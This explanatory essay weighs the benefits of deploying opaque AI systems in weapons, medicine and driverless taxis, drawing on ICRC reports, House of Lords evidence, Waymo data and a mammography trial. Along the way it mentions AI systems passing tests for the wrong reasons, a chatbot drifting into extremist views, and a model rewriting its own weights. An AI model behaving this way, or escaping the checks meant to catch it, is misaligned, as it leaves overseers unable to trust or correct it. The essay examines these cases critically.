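# Whether the benefits of AI justify deploying systems whose actions cannot always be explained

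## What does it mean that an AI system cannot be explained or that its behaviour changes?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque, or a "black box", when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Large language models and most image-recognition programs are opaque in this sense. Even an engineer who built such a system and can open every file in it may still be unable to say why it labelled one photograph a tank and the next a tractor. Critics also worry that a system may not behave after release as it did in testing.

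Opaque systems are already used where mistakes can kill people. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Palantir's MetaConstellation, which merges data from satellites, radars and social media and uses machine learning to pick out vehicles and structures. It also describes a face-recognition service that Clearview AI has offered to Ukraine, and notes that similar aids are entering medicine. Self-driving cars rely on opaque software to detect what is on the road, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) reports that they still fail in rare situations, sometimes fatally.

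### How a network comes to act on patterns no one wrote

A programmer could try to write rules for a drone's camera software to recognise military vehicles. Many air-defence weapons use rules, according to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict. The software fires if an incoming object moves within a certain range of speeds and on a certain trajectory, and anyone with the source code can read the rule. It is much harder to write a rule for recognising a truck seen from above, half behind a tree, so developers train a neural network instead.

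*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure for training a neural network to classify images. Developers collect images and label them correctly. They choose an architecture made up of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The weights start at arbitrary values, so the first outputs are little better than guesses. A loss function measures how wrong each output is. A common one is (y − f(x))², the squared difference between the correct answer y and the network's output f(x) for the image x. The learning algorithm calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the average loss, changes all the weights slightly, and repeats. The developers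 then test the network on images not used in training and release it if it scores well.

The developers gave the network examples and a measure of error, but no definition of a truck. Whatever the trained network responds to is encoded somewhere in its weights. It could be an outline, a shadow, or perhaps the kind of road on which the trucks in the training photographs happened to stand.

The training procedure is well understood. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students write the central algorithm as an exercise. The obscurity begins with the trained network, though *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) observes that even this is fully transparent as mathematics, since one can write down every multiplication in it. But people cannot translate those multiplications into statements about things in the world, such as trucks.

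### Opacity in practice and in principle

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two reasons why people cannot understand a system. The first is opacity in practice, where the system is too large to review and reviewing it takes specialist skill. A specialist could look up any single weight in the drone's network, but developers may retrain the model within weeks or months, before a full review could finish. The second is opacity in principle, where no one, user or developer, can understand the system at all. The relevant mathematics may not exist yet, the layers may contain nothing that a person can match to a part of the task, or the system may be allowed to rewrite its own program while running, so that nobody can say with certainty afterwards what code was in operation. Wood and Rebera think that virtually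 every system trained on large data sets is opaque in both ways.

Secrecy can also make a system opaque. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which traces the philosophical term "epistemic opacity" to Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations, lists restricted access among its possible sources. A company can remove that kind of opacity by opening its files. The harder dispute is about what remains unclear after everyone has full access. In *Deep opacity and AI*, Müller (2025) grades opacity by who lacks knowledge of the system: the people it affects, the analysts who study it, or, in the most extreme case, analysts who could not possibly know what it might do.

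Stein and Raidl give the most careful argument that some opacity is unavoidable in principle, and it concerns how a network learned rather than what it learned. They argue that training resembles the complex systems of natural science. Small differences in the starting weights can change the result, much as a slight nudge can decide which side of a roof a ball on the ridge rolls down. Training also feeds its own results back into the next step and varies with the data. Without these properties it would no longer be the same kind of learning, so some opacity "may hence be irreducible". But an untraceable training history does not prove that nobody will ever be able to read the finished network. It seems safer to take "cannot be explained" as a statement about present knowledge, meaning that no one can now say, in terms a person could use, why a particular output appeared.

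### Explained, reliable, predictable

An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output, in terms a person can use. For the drone, it might be a picture highlighting the parts of the image that most influenced the label "truck". A separate method usually generates this picture afterwards, and it may not match what the network computed. An interpretable model does not need a separate explanation, because it is simple enough for a person to follow its actual reasoning. For example, if the drone flagged every warm object more than five metres long, its crew could check that rule in their heads.

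They would also find that the five-metre rule flags buses, which makes it unreliable near a town. Reliability is how often a system performs correctly under stated conditions, and it is separate from explainability. If the opaque network names the vehicle correctly in 98 of every 100 daylight images, it is much the better recogniser, even though nobody can explain any of those 98 answers. However, that score applies only to daylight and does not measure how well the network performs in fog.

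Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do in a given situation. A reliable system can still be hard to predict in a single case. For example, a crew may trust that the network gets 98 of 100 images right without knowing which two it will get wrong. The ICRC further distinguishes between knowing the process by which a system works and knowing the outcome of using it, and gives the landmine as an example. A mine may go off every time enough weight presses on it, and its mechanism is easy to explain, but the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it or when.

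Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, discusses a case from Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), in which a drone is sent to map a network of tunnels. No one can list its movements beforehand, because no one knows what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier on that mission, and that the useful question is whether people can predict what the drone will do *given* what it encounters. That standard is fair for a mapping drone but incomplete for an armed one, because a commander must also foresee whom the weapon will hit, and knowing how it responds to a truck does not tell the commander who is driving it. As the ICRC notes, limits on the area and time of operation can reduce that uncertainty without anyone explaining the software.

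### Four ways behaviour can change

The drone's network can begin to fail without having changed since its release, because snow or new camouflage has changed what the camera sees. UNIDIR (2021), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, warns that autonomous systems cannot always match their test performance in use, and that some of the resulting failures are inevitable and impossible to anticipate. An opponent can also cause such failures deliberately. The ICRC cites research in which a few small stickers made image-recognition software mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Any fixed model can fail when its inputs change, so this remains the most common source of changed behaviour in 2026.

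Randomness also makes behaviour vary, and people easily mistake this for change in the system itself. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software around it usually uses those probabilities to pick one at random, so the same question can get different answers. When the model is an agent that takes many steps, a small early difference may lead to quite different actions. Operators can reduce the randomness. This variation is common in language models, but Wood and Rebera note that many narrow applications are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output.

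Behaviour also changes through routine software updates, when a developer replaces the model with a new version that may handle some cases worse. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, recommends a controlled cycle in which developers log what happened in use, identify the gaps, retrain the model away from the field, test old and new skills together, and release the new version only if the results pass thresholds set in advance. Behaviour then changes in steps, at times that someone has chosen.

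A system that learns in situ keeps learning after deployment, which may refine its existing behaviour or add new behaviour. The ICRC's 2019 report gives the example of a chatbot that learned from the public in this way and soon voiced extremist views. Most deployed systems, however, do not learn from experience once training ends, according to *NeuroAI and Beyond*, and telling a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. One reason systems are not updated this way is that new learning tends to overwrite old skills, which is why *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes current language models as largely static. Another is that test reports and sign-offs refer to one particular set of weights, so a system that keeps learning loses its certification. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) considers this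 a greater drawback of learning in deployment than the computing time.

Researchers are beginning to overcome the technical barrier to AI systems learning after their initial training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its graded answers. The model edited the weights without any conventional training and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) presents a robot system that adds skills after release while its base network stays frozen. Its rate of successful actions rose by 13.9 percentage points on slightly unfamiliar cases.

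An AI system's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes systems whose abilities now sit partly in external memory and stored skills. An assistant that keeps notes on past tasks, for example, can act differently next week. This matters to anyone relying on last month's test, even if some researchers would not call the change learning. A statement that "the model is frozen" therefore gives less assurance than it seems to.

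### Advice, action and the human in the loop

The consequences of an unexplained error depend on whether a person checks the system's output before it leads to action. Wood and Rebera imagine an opaque recognition system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. If the system only advises, a human reviews the video, sees no weapon and takes no further action. If the same software is built into a weapon that attacks whatever it flags, the same error may kill. The first case is decision support, in which AI advises a person who formally makes the decision. The second is an autonomous weapon, which the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

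Writers on the subject classify human involvement by whether a person is in, on or off the "loop". With a human in the loop, a drone may propose a target but cannot fire until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the drone acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human off the loop, nobody supervises the drone during the mission.

These labels describe how supervision is supposed to work. An operator on the loop can supervise a system only if they know what is going on, have time to act and have a working means of intervening. The ICRC's 2019 report mentions air-defence systems that shot down friendly aircraft before operators could deactivate the systems. A person in the loop may approve whatever the machine proposes, a habit known as automation bias.

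Autonomy and opacity are separate properties, though debates about "killer robots" often conflate them. The same report cites a 2017 count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of 49 existing weapon systems that met the ICRC's definition of autonomous. Such weapons generally followed simple, readable rules. The ICRC wrote in 2026 that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, almost always under real-time supervision, but that they are rapidly bringing AI into targeting. This trend combines autonomy and opacity in the same weapon.

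### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who defend opaque systems may be claiming that opacity is no objection, that opacity alone is not a sufficient objection, or that the benefits justify using the systems. The last claim is the boldest in practice.

Suppose two drones cost the same and make equally few mistakes in tests, but engineers can read the reasoning of only one. Someone who thinks opacity is no objection must be indifferent between them, while someone who thinks it is an objection but not a decisive one will choose the readable drone. The second person will switch to the opaque drone if it turns out to make enough fewer mistakes. Neither view settles whether anyone should fly either drone. That requires evidence about how much good a particular system does in a particular place, whom it harms, and what people would use instead.

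Wood mostly takes the middle position and holds that opacity is not automatically a problem, giving the example of AI pilots for combat between fighter jets, where there is little chance of mistaking the target. The ICRC, however, holds that nobody can lawfully use an autonomous weapon that prevents its user from being able to "understand, predict or explain" its output, because that would amount to firing blind. The "or" leaves unclear whether this rules out a weapon whose responses its crew can predict very well but cannot explain.

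In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired senior legal officer of the Royal Air Force, warns that a system may pass its tests by reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and that the same reasons may later produce a disaster. Opacity therefore counts against a system, but Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set the required level according to the system's purpose and how bad a failure would be. A state taking this approach could reject a blanket ban on opaque systems and still turn down every one that a manufacturer offers it.

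## What is the argument for deploying systems that cannot be explained?

A hospital or an army that turns down an opaque system still has to get the work done. Somebody will read the scans or watch the drone's video instead, and that person will also make mistakes. The argument for deployment rests on this comparison. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether to use a system should depend on its expected harm and benefit, compared with whatever would do the job otherwise. (Moral)
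2. People can measure that harm and benefit without being able to explain the system's outputs. (Factual)
3. Some opaque systems do better than the alternative. (Factual)
4. Refusing those systems because they are opaque therefore costs lives or welfare, and is wrong unless something else outweighs the loss. (Conclusion)

No experiment could refute the first premise, but people reject it if they think, for instance, that a patient has a right to reasons however good the results are. The second and third premises are factual claims that could be true of reading X-rays and false of choosing targets, so supporters have to establish them for each task. The second also depends on a moral judgement, because nobody can add up harms without deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed tumour. The two factual premises imply that refusing to deploy these systems leads to deaths, but the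 conclusion that refusing is wrong also requires the first premise.

### Medicine's unexplained treatments

The second premise looks most plausible in medicine, where doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions*, notes that doctors gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. They have given lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and they are still uncertain why it works.

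London is answering critics who would accept a less accurate model so that doctors could follow its reasoning. He thinks they wrongly have in mind a science like structural engineering, where engineers can explain why a bridge will carry a load because they know the relevant mechanics almost completely. Medical theories are much less complete and often turn out to be false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that the theory was wrong. Many people expected high doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one large trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because, among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements developed more cancer and died more often than the control group. About half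 of the drugs that reach the last phase of trials fail there.

In these cases trials protected patients, while the explanations doctors had did not. London concludes that it is a "lethal prejudice" to always prefer simpler models without evidence of some benefit that makes up for their extra errors.

The history supports London on that point, but it justifies less than people who cite aspirin sometimes suppose. London would not let a hospital install a model just because it scored well on old records. He wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks for which it has been validated, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants developers to test it on data from varied settings and run trials that compare it with standard care on outcomes patients care about, and he wants hospitals to keep auditing it afterwards. Trial evidence also goes out of date faster for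 software than for lithium, because lithium stays the same while a developer may replace a model within months.

How much a doctor can check also matters. In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman opposes black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but does not oppose every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

### Dear's proposal to measure people first

Keith Dear wants armed forces to apply a similar test, which he calls baselining, to weapons. Dear was an intelligence officer for 18 years and advised a British prime minister on science and technology before joining the computing company Fujitsu. He made the proposal in a personal capacity in the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 20 April.

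Testers would put people, then the machine, through the same scenarios in a simulator and count how often each made errors such as firing at something harmless or failing to notice a threat. If the machine made both kinds of error less often, particularly under pressure, Dear thought it would be unethical *not* to give it the authority to act. He suggested that a parent might one day sue the Ministry of Defence for leaving a decision to a person when statistics showed that a machine would have been much less likely to kill their son or daughter.

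Before delegating, a commander would check the machine's training data, its limits and its orders, none of which requires explaining an individual output. Dear argued that officers already treat their human subordinates in much the same way.

Dear gave the committee a method, baselining, but no error rates. Four weeks earlier, Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, had objected that the case for machine judgement lacks empirical support and relies on comparing a bad decision by a person with a hypothetically good one by a machine (House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 23 March 2023). Baselining would answer that objection if someone carried it out with realistic scenarios.

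Choosing the scenarios is difficult. In a later Lords debate, reported in Hansard (2024), Earl Attlee imagined a drone that finds an enemy armoured unit. The vehicles are parked close together in the open without camouflage, and the crews are sitting around campfires a few hundred metres away. An officer who had read that enemy morale was crumbling would see that the unit had given up and that attacking it would be unlawful. The drone might detect only the tanks, and if the simulator contained only ordinary engagements, the drone could get a perfect score and still attack these men.

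Some machines do jobs that no group of people does, so testers have no human error rate to compare with theirs. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London who gave evidence beside Dear, mentioned one, a swarm of 10,000 aircraft.

Baselining also measures errors per decision, and a new weapon may change the number of decisions. Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, told the March session that precision weapons had made some strikes lawful that would previously have caused too much civilian harm. Commanders then carried out strikes they would otherwise have called off. The political theorist Elke Schwarz argued similarly in Computer Weekly's *Lords AI weapons committee holds first evidence session* that the convenience of drones lowers the threshold for using force. Suppose a weapon cuts civilian deaths per strike by a third, but the number of strikes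 doubles. Total deaths rise by a third, even though the weapon does better in every baselining exercise. The first premise therefore has to compare using the weapon with what the army would have done without it, which is sometimes not to strike at all.

Hinds's deeper objection was that the law of war is about "processes, not just results". A commander who weighs the expected civilian harm in good faith, using the information available, may act lawfully even if the attack kills far more civilians than anyone expected. By the same reasoning, a low error rate does not show that anybody weighed the harm. Dear would answer that testers can also examine a machine on the law's requirements, such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians. That seems right for recognising a tank, but it is much less convincing for deciding whether destroying the tank is worth the likely civilian deaths. Lubell said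 no AI system could make that judgement, and armies left it to people. Baselining is therefore a better argument for letting a machine identify things than for letting it decide to attack them.

### A worked example

Suppose an army has to clear a road with 10,000 suspicious spots, 200 of which hide mines. It can send human searchers or use an opaque detector. The army counts a missed mine as 10 units of harm and a false alarm, which wastes time on digging, as 1.

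| | Missed mines | False alarms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% of 200 = 20 | 3% of 9,800 = 294 | 20 × 10 + 294 = 494 |
| Machine | 6% of 200 = 12 | 2% of 9,800 = 196 | 12 × 10 + 196 = 316 |

The machine does 178 units less harm. It makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it would do less harm however the army weighed a missed mine against a false alarm. Real comparisons may be harder. If the machine raised false alarms on 4% of the harmless spots, its total would be 512 and people would do slightly better. The machine would then do less harm only if a missed mine were more than 12.25 times as bad as a false alarm, and the army cannot determine that by testing.

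Now suppose the enemy may start laying a new type of mine that the machine cannot detect. If it misses all 200, its harm is 2,000 even without a single false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that this happens, and assume for now that people would find the new mines as well as the old ones. The machine's expected harm is

316 × (1 − *p*) + 2,000 × *p*

and this equals the 494 units for people when

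*p* = (494 − 316) / (2,000 − 316) = 178 / 1,684 ≈ 10.6%.

If the probability of new mines is higher than that, the army should send people, even though the machine did better than people in every test with the old mines. The break-even probability rises if people would also do worse with the new mines. For example, it would be 12.9% if the new mines raised the harm from sending people to 800.

Opacity matters because it makes *p* hard to estimate. If the detector followed a readable rule, such as flagging any buried object that contains more than a certain amount of metal, its engineers would know that it would miss a plastic mine, and intelligence officers could try to find out whether the enemy has any. Nobody knows exactly what an opaque network responds to, so nobody can list the changes that would make it fail. These might include a plastic casing, wet soil or a different shade of gravel.

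More testing helps only if the conditions vary. Testing another 10,000 spots on the same road would give the army a more precise figure for the old mines but almost no information about *p*. If the army could instead draw test conditions at random from all those it will meet, it would need 27 trials in a row without a breakdown to be 95% confident that *p* is below 10.6%. This is because a machine with a 10.6% chance of breaking down each time would pass all 27 about one time in twenty. Even this estimate is too optimistic, because an enemy will look for mines that work rather than choose them at random. Baroness Hodgson, who sat on the Lords committee, said in the debate reported in Hansard that the opacity of algorithms makes it hard to judge whether they are accurate, and that people may not know for sure until they deploy them.

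However, an army that cannot estimate *p* can still limit the damage. Suppose people recheck a sample of the machine's work, discover the failure after 1,000 spots, and take over the remaining 9,000. Harm in the bad case is then about 645 instead of 2,000, and the machine remains the better choice until *p* passes 54%. This requires people who can still find mines and a commander who will stop using the machine when they report trouble, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

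### Would rivals gain from delay?

An enemy may not wait for better evidence, which gives military planners another reason to accept a high value of *p*. Payne told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that the public would probably hold machines to a higher standard than people, as it seems to with robotic surgery and self-driving cars. But he expected the opposite pressure from a "security dilemma", in which each state arms to protect itself, making its rivals feel less safe, so they arm too. He predicted, without recommending it, that this would lead to less exacting standards for weapons than for transport or healthcare.

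Earl Attlee gave a more concrete version of this argument. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, and a drone that has to wait for approval is useless once the link is gone. He argued that an army fighting for survival would have to let its drones choose targets if they could. He had described the men around the campfires minutes earlier, and he did not think the military need solved that problem.

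The United States has made a version of this argument official policy. The Secretary of War tells commanders in the Department of War (2026) AI strategy, a memorandum of 9 January, to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want. The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also calls for arrangements with suppliers to let the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the US Navy has since adopted the same trade-off. The department's generative AI platform had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026,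 up from 80,000 when it opened in December 2025.

The sentence about alignment concerns systems that behave badly, not systems that nobody can explain. But the less people understand a model, the harder it is to tell how imperfect its alignment is. The memorandum contains no estimate of either risk, so readers have to take the comparison on trust.

The mine-clearing example shows that rivalry can justify taking more risk. Suppose that searching by hand is so slow that the enemy gains an advantage worth 500 units of harm. The total harm from searching by hand is then 994 units. The break-even probability would rise from 10.6% to 40% if a broken detector still denied the enemy that advantage. But if the army's vehicles are blowing up on undetected mines, it probably suffers the 500 units as well, which raises the harm in the bad case to 2,500 units and puts the threshold at 31%. The need for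 speed also does not make the detector more likely to work, and *p* is likely to be higher in war because someone is trying to cause the failure.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, warns in Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race* that the pursuit of speed can push aside research on safety and security. The article adds that the result could be weapons that nobody has thoroughly tested. In an interview published by Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre rejects the idea of an arms race in spending, since AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget. He thinks states are competing instead over whose armed forces can adopt the technology successfully. An army does not win that competition by quickly fielding software its soldiers cannot rely on.

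Rivalry is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the case for deployment. Dear tells an army to measure first and delegate afterwards, but a 30-day target leaves little time to measure anything, and each new model makes earlier results less relevant. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the Department of War for measuring success by the speed of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. This is a little unfair, because the department also orders officials to track the effect of AI on missions and to gather feedback from field experiments within days. But these measurements come after deployment. That may be acceptable for software that drafts reports, but a fault in a weapon may be discovered only after it has killed a civilian.

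A state also does not have to copy whatever its rivals build. James Black of the research organisation RAND Europe told the April session that a country unwilling to use swarms could invest in ways of stopping them. Drone Wars' *Lords Committee on AI in Weapons Systems* (2023) objects that the argument "the enemy will do it" would justify abandoning any legal limit, since someone can always break it. The campaign group argues that states accept such limits because of the standards they set for themselves, not in exchange for good behaviour by others.

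Haste can create the danger it is supposed to prevent. Payne described a war game run by RAND in the United States, in which mixed teams of people and machines faced each other. Neither side knew how much the other had handed over to automatic systems, so the players felt they had to strike first, and the conflict escalated quickly.

The argument from rivalry is strongest when there is no slower alternative. Black's example was a ship under attack from a hypersonic missile, where the crew's only alternative to using the system is to be hit. For most other uses, rivalry is a reason to spend more on testing so that it finishes sooner.

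### Better on average, worse for some

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued for opaque systems with a question on Twitter, reproduced in *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*. He asked readers to suppose they had cancer and could choose between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and a black-box AI surgeon that cures 90% but cannot explain how it works: "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" Hinton had defended medical black boxes before, observing in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* that people recognise a handwritten number without being able to explain how.

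Among 1,000 patients, Hinton's AI surgeon would cure 100 more than the human surgeon, which is a strong argument against banning every opaque system. But the patient in his example knows that the AI's cure rate is 90% and can presumably expect it to stay the same. In practice, someone has to establish that rate and show that it still holds in the hospital using the system, and opacity makes this harder.

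The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied by asking about the other 10%. If developers trained the AI surgeon mostly on white men, it might do consistently worse for women and black patients, so the right choice would depend on who "you" are. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* extends this to a general point about averages. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 900 of the 1,000 patients have typical tumours and 100 have unusual ones. The AI surgeon cures 855 of the first group and 45 of the second, or 900 in total. The human surgeon cures 80% of each group, or 720 and 80. A patient with an unusual tumour is far better off with the human, who cures 80% of such patients, than with the AI, which cures 45%. If the hospital sends each patient to the surgeon who does better with that kind of tumour, it cures 935, more than either surgeon would alone.

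*Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética*, an article from the University of Chile, likewise calls Hinton's choice a misleading dichotomy and argues that which surgeon is preferable depends on how complex the cancer is and how typical the patient is. The hospital can use records of who recovered to work out which surgeon is better for which cases, without explaining the AI surgeon. But someone must first suspect that unusual tumours should be counted separately, and an opaque system gives few clues about which cases to separate.

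Sorting patients does not remove the problem entirely, because even a system that is better for every group will harm some people whom the alternative would have spared. In the mine-clearing example, the machine misses 12 mines and people miss 20. Suppose people would have found 5 of the 12 that the machine misses. A man who steps on one of those 5 loses his leg because the army chose the machine. The machine also found 13 mines that people would have missed, but finding them saved other people's legs. Adding up the total treats their gain as if it made up for his loss.

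The best reply is to look at the choice before anyone knows where the mines are. With the machine, everyone who will use the road faces 12 hidden mines instead of 20, so each of them has reason to choose it for their own sake. The army is lowering the risk for all of them, including the man who is later unlucky, so it is not sacrificing one person for others. If the army refused the machine, anyone who stepped on one of the other 13 mines could make the same complaint, and there would be more such people.

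This reply works when the people who bear the risk are the people who benefit, and when nobody can tell in advance who will lose. The case of the patient with the unusual tumour fails the second condition, since the hospital could have known that the AI surgeon was the worse choice for her. The first condition often fails for civilians near a battlefield. An autonomous weapon may protect the soldiers who send it while endangering families who live beside its targets and who, unlike Hinton's patient, do not get to choose. Speaking about such weapons to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee, Lubell asked, "Better for whom?" To answer him, an army would have to show that the weapon lowers the risk to those families, counting any extra strikes it makes possible.

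## What benefits and harms have such systems shown in use?

Driverless taxis also endanger people who never chose them, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and they have now driven far enough for researchers to measure how often they injure people. Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected of human drivers over the same distance, and 9 that injured a cyclist, compared with about 65. City driving probably provides the best evidence that an opaque system can do a dangerous job better than people. The evidence from breast screening is also good, but there is very little on weapons.

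### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo reports that its driverless taxis have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. These rates include crashes that hurt anyone, inside or outside the taxi, whoever was at fault. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% rarer, with roughly 3 instead of the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The company says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths alone.

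Waymo calculated the human injury-crash rate from police crash records and traffic counts in the areas where it operates. It included only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets and gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. Because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, Waymo also scaled up the human rate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and the taxis would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

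The human drivers in this comparison include drunk and exhausted ones, and many drive old cars. Waymo defends the comparison because its taxis replace actual traffic. That is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow them, but it tells a sober person with a new car less. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re offers that person a closer comparison. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021.

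The 82% figure also combines results from every version of the software that has driven without a human. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for reliable statistics. But a passenger rides with only one version, and if a release made the cars somewhat worse, the average could hide that for months.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has studied Waymo's crash record independently. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than people did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Its rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco,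 and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own analysis found a 90% reduction in San Francisco. The two studies count different kinds of crash over different periods, but such a wide gap is a reason to treat any single percentage with caution.

Even this check relied on mileage that Waymo chose to publish. Its competitors do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate how often their cars crash per mile.

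### California's freeway ban

Waymo's crash comparisons exclude freeways because it has driven too few miles on them. It began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. By May 2026 its cars had repeatedly driven into closed construction zones, and the company stopped freeway rides. Roads and Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents and describes the recall of about 4,000 vehicles that followed as the fleet's sixth. According to the recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or they may have failed to recognise the construction zone at all.

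Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in July. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. It says the incidents in the construction zones involved no injuries or collisions.

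These failures do not contradict the record on city streets, though most licensed drivers would avoid a closed lane without thinking. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also lists a recall of about 3,000 cars in December 2025, after several had passed school buses with their red lights flashing, and a pause in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

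A careless driver endangers the people near one car, but Waymo's cars share software, so a fault is present in thousands of them at once. This may be why three of them entered the same closure. Shared software also let the regulator stop the dangerous behaviour across the whole fleet with one order while leaving the taxis on city streets. The regulator will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News. It did not ask anyone to explain the network.

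As with weapons, greater use of robotaxis can offset a lower rate of harm. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added vehicles, even though the crash rate per mile is falling. At the rates Waymo reports, injuries in a city would rise overall only if more than five and a half robotaxi miles replaced each human-driven mile. But a robotaxi ride that replaces a train journey probably adds some risk, however short the ride.

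### Breast screening and chest X-rays

Waymo's comparison cannot fully rule out that some unmeasured difference between its journeys and other people's favoured its cars. A randomised trial largely removes that doubt, because chance decides who is assigned to the AI system. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial that enrolled 105,934 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's breast X-ray, as is normal practice. In the other, an AI system gave each X-ray a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious spots for them.

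The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table also includes detection rates from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
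| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise interval cancers by more than 20%. They estimated 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore met its target but did not establish that interval cancers fell. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* overstates the evidence when it reports "fewer missed cancer cases" on the basis of 82 interval cancers with AI against 93 without it.

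Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 instead of 5.0 would have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78%. Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore comes from the extra cancers found. Finding them helps only if they would otherwise have done harm, and some might never have done so, which would make them cases of overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

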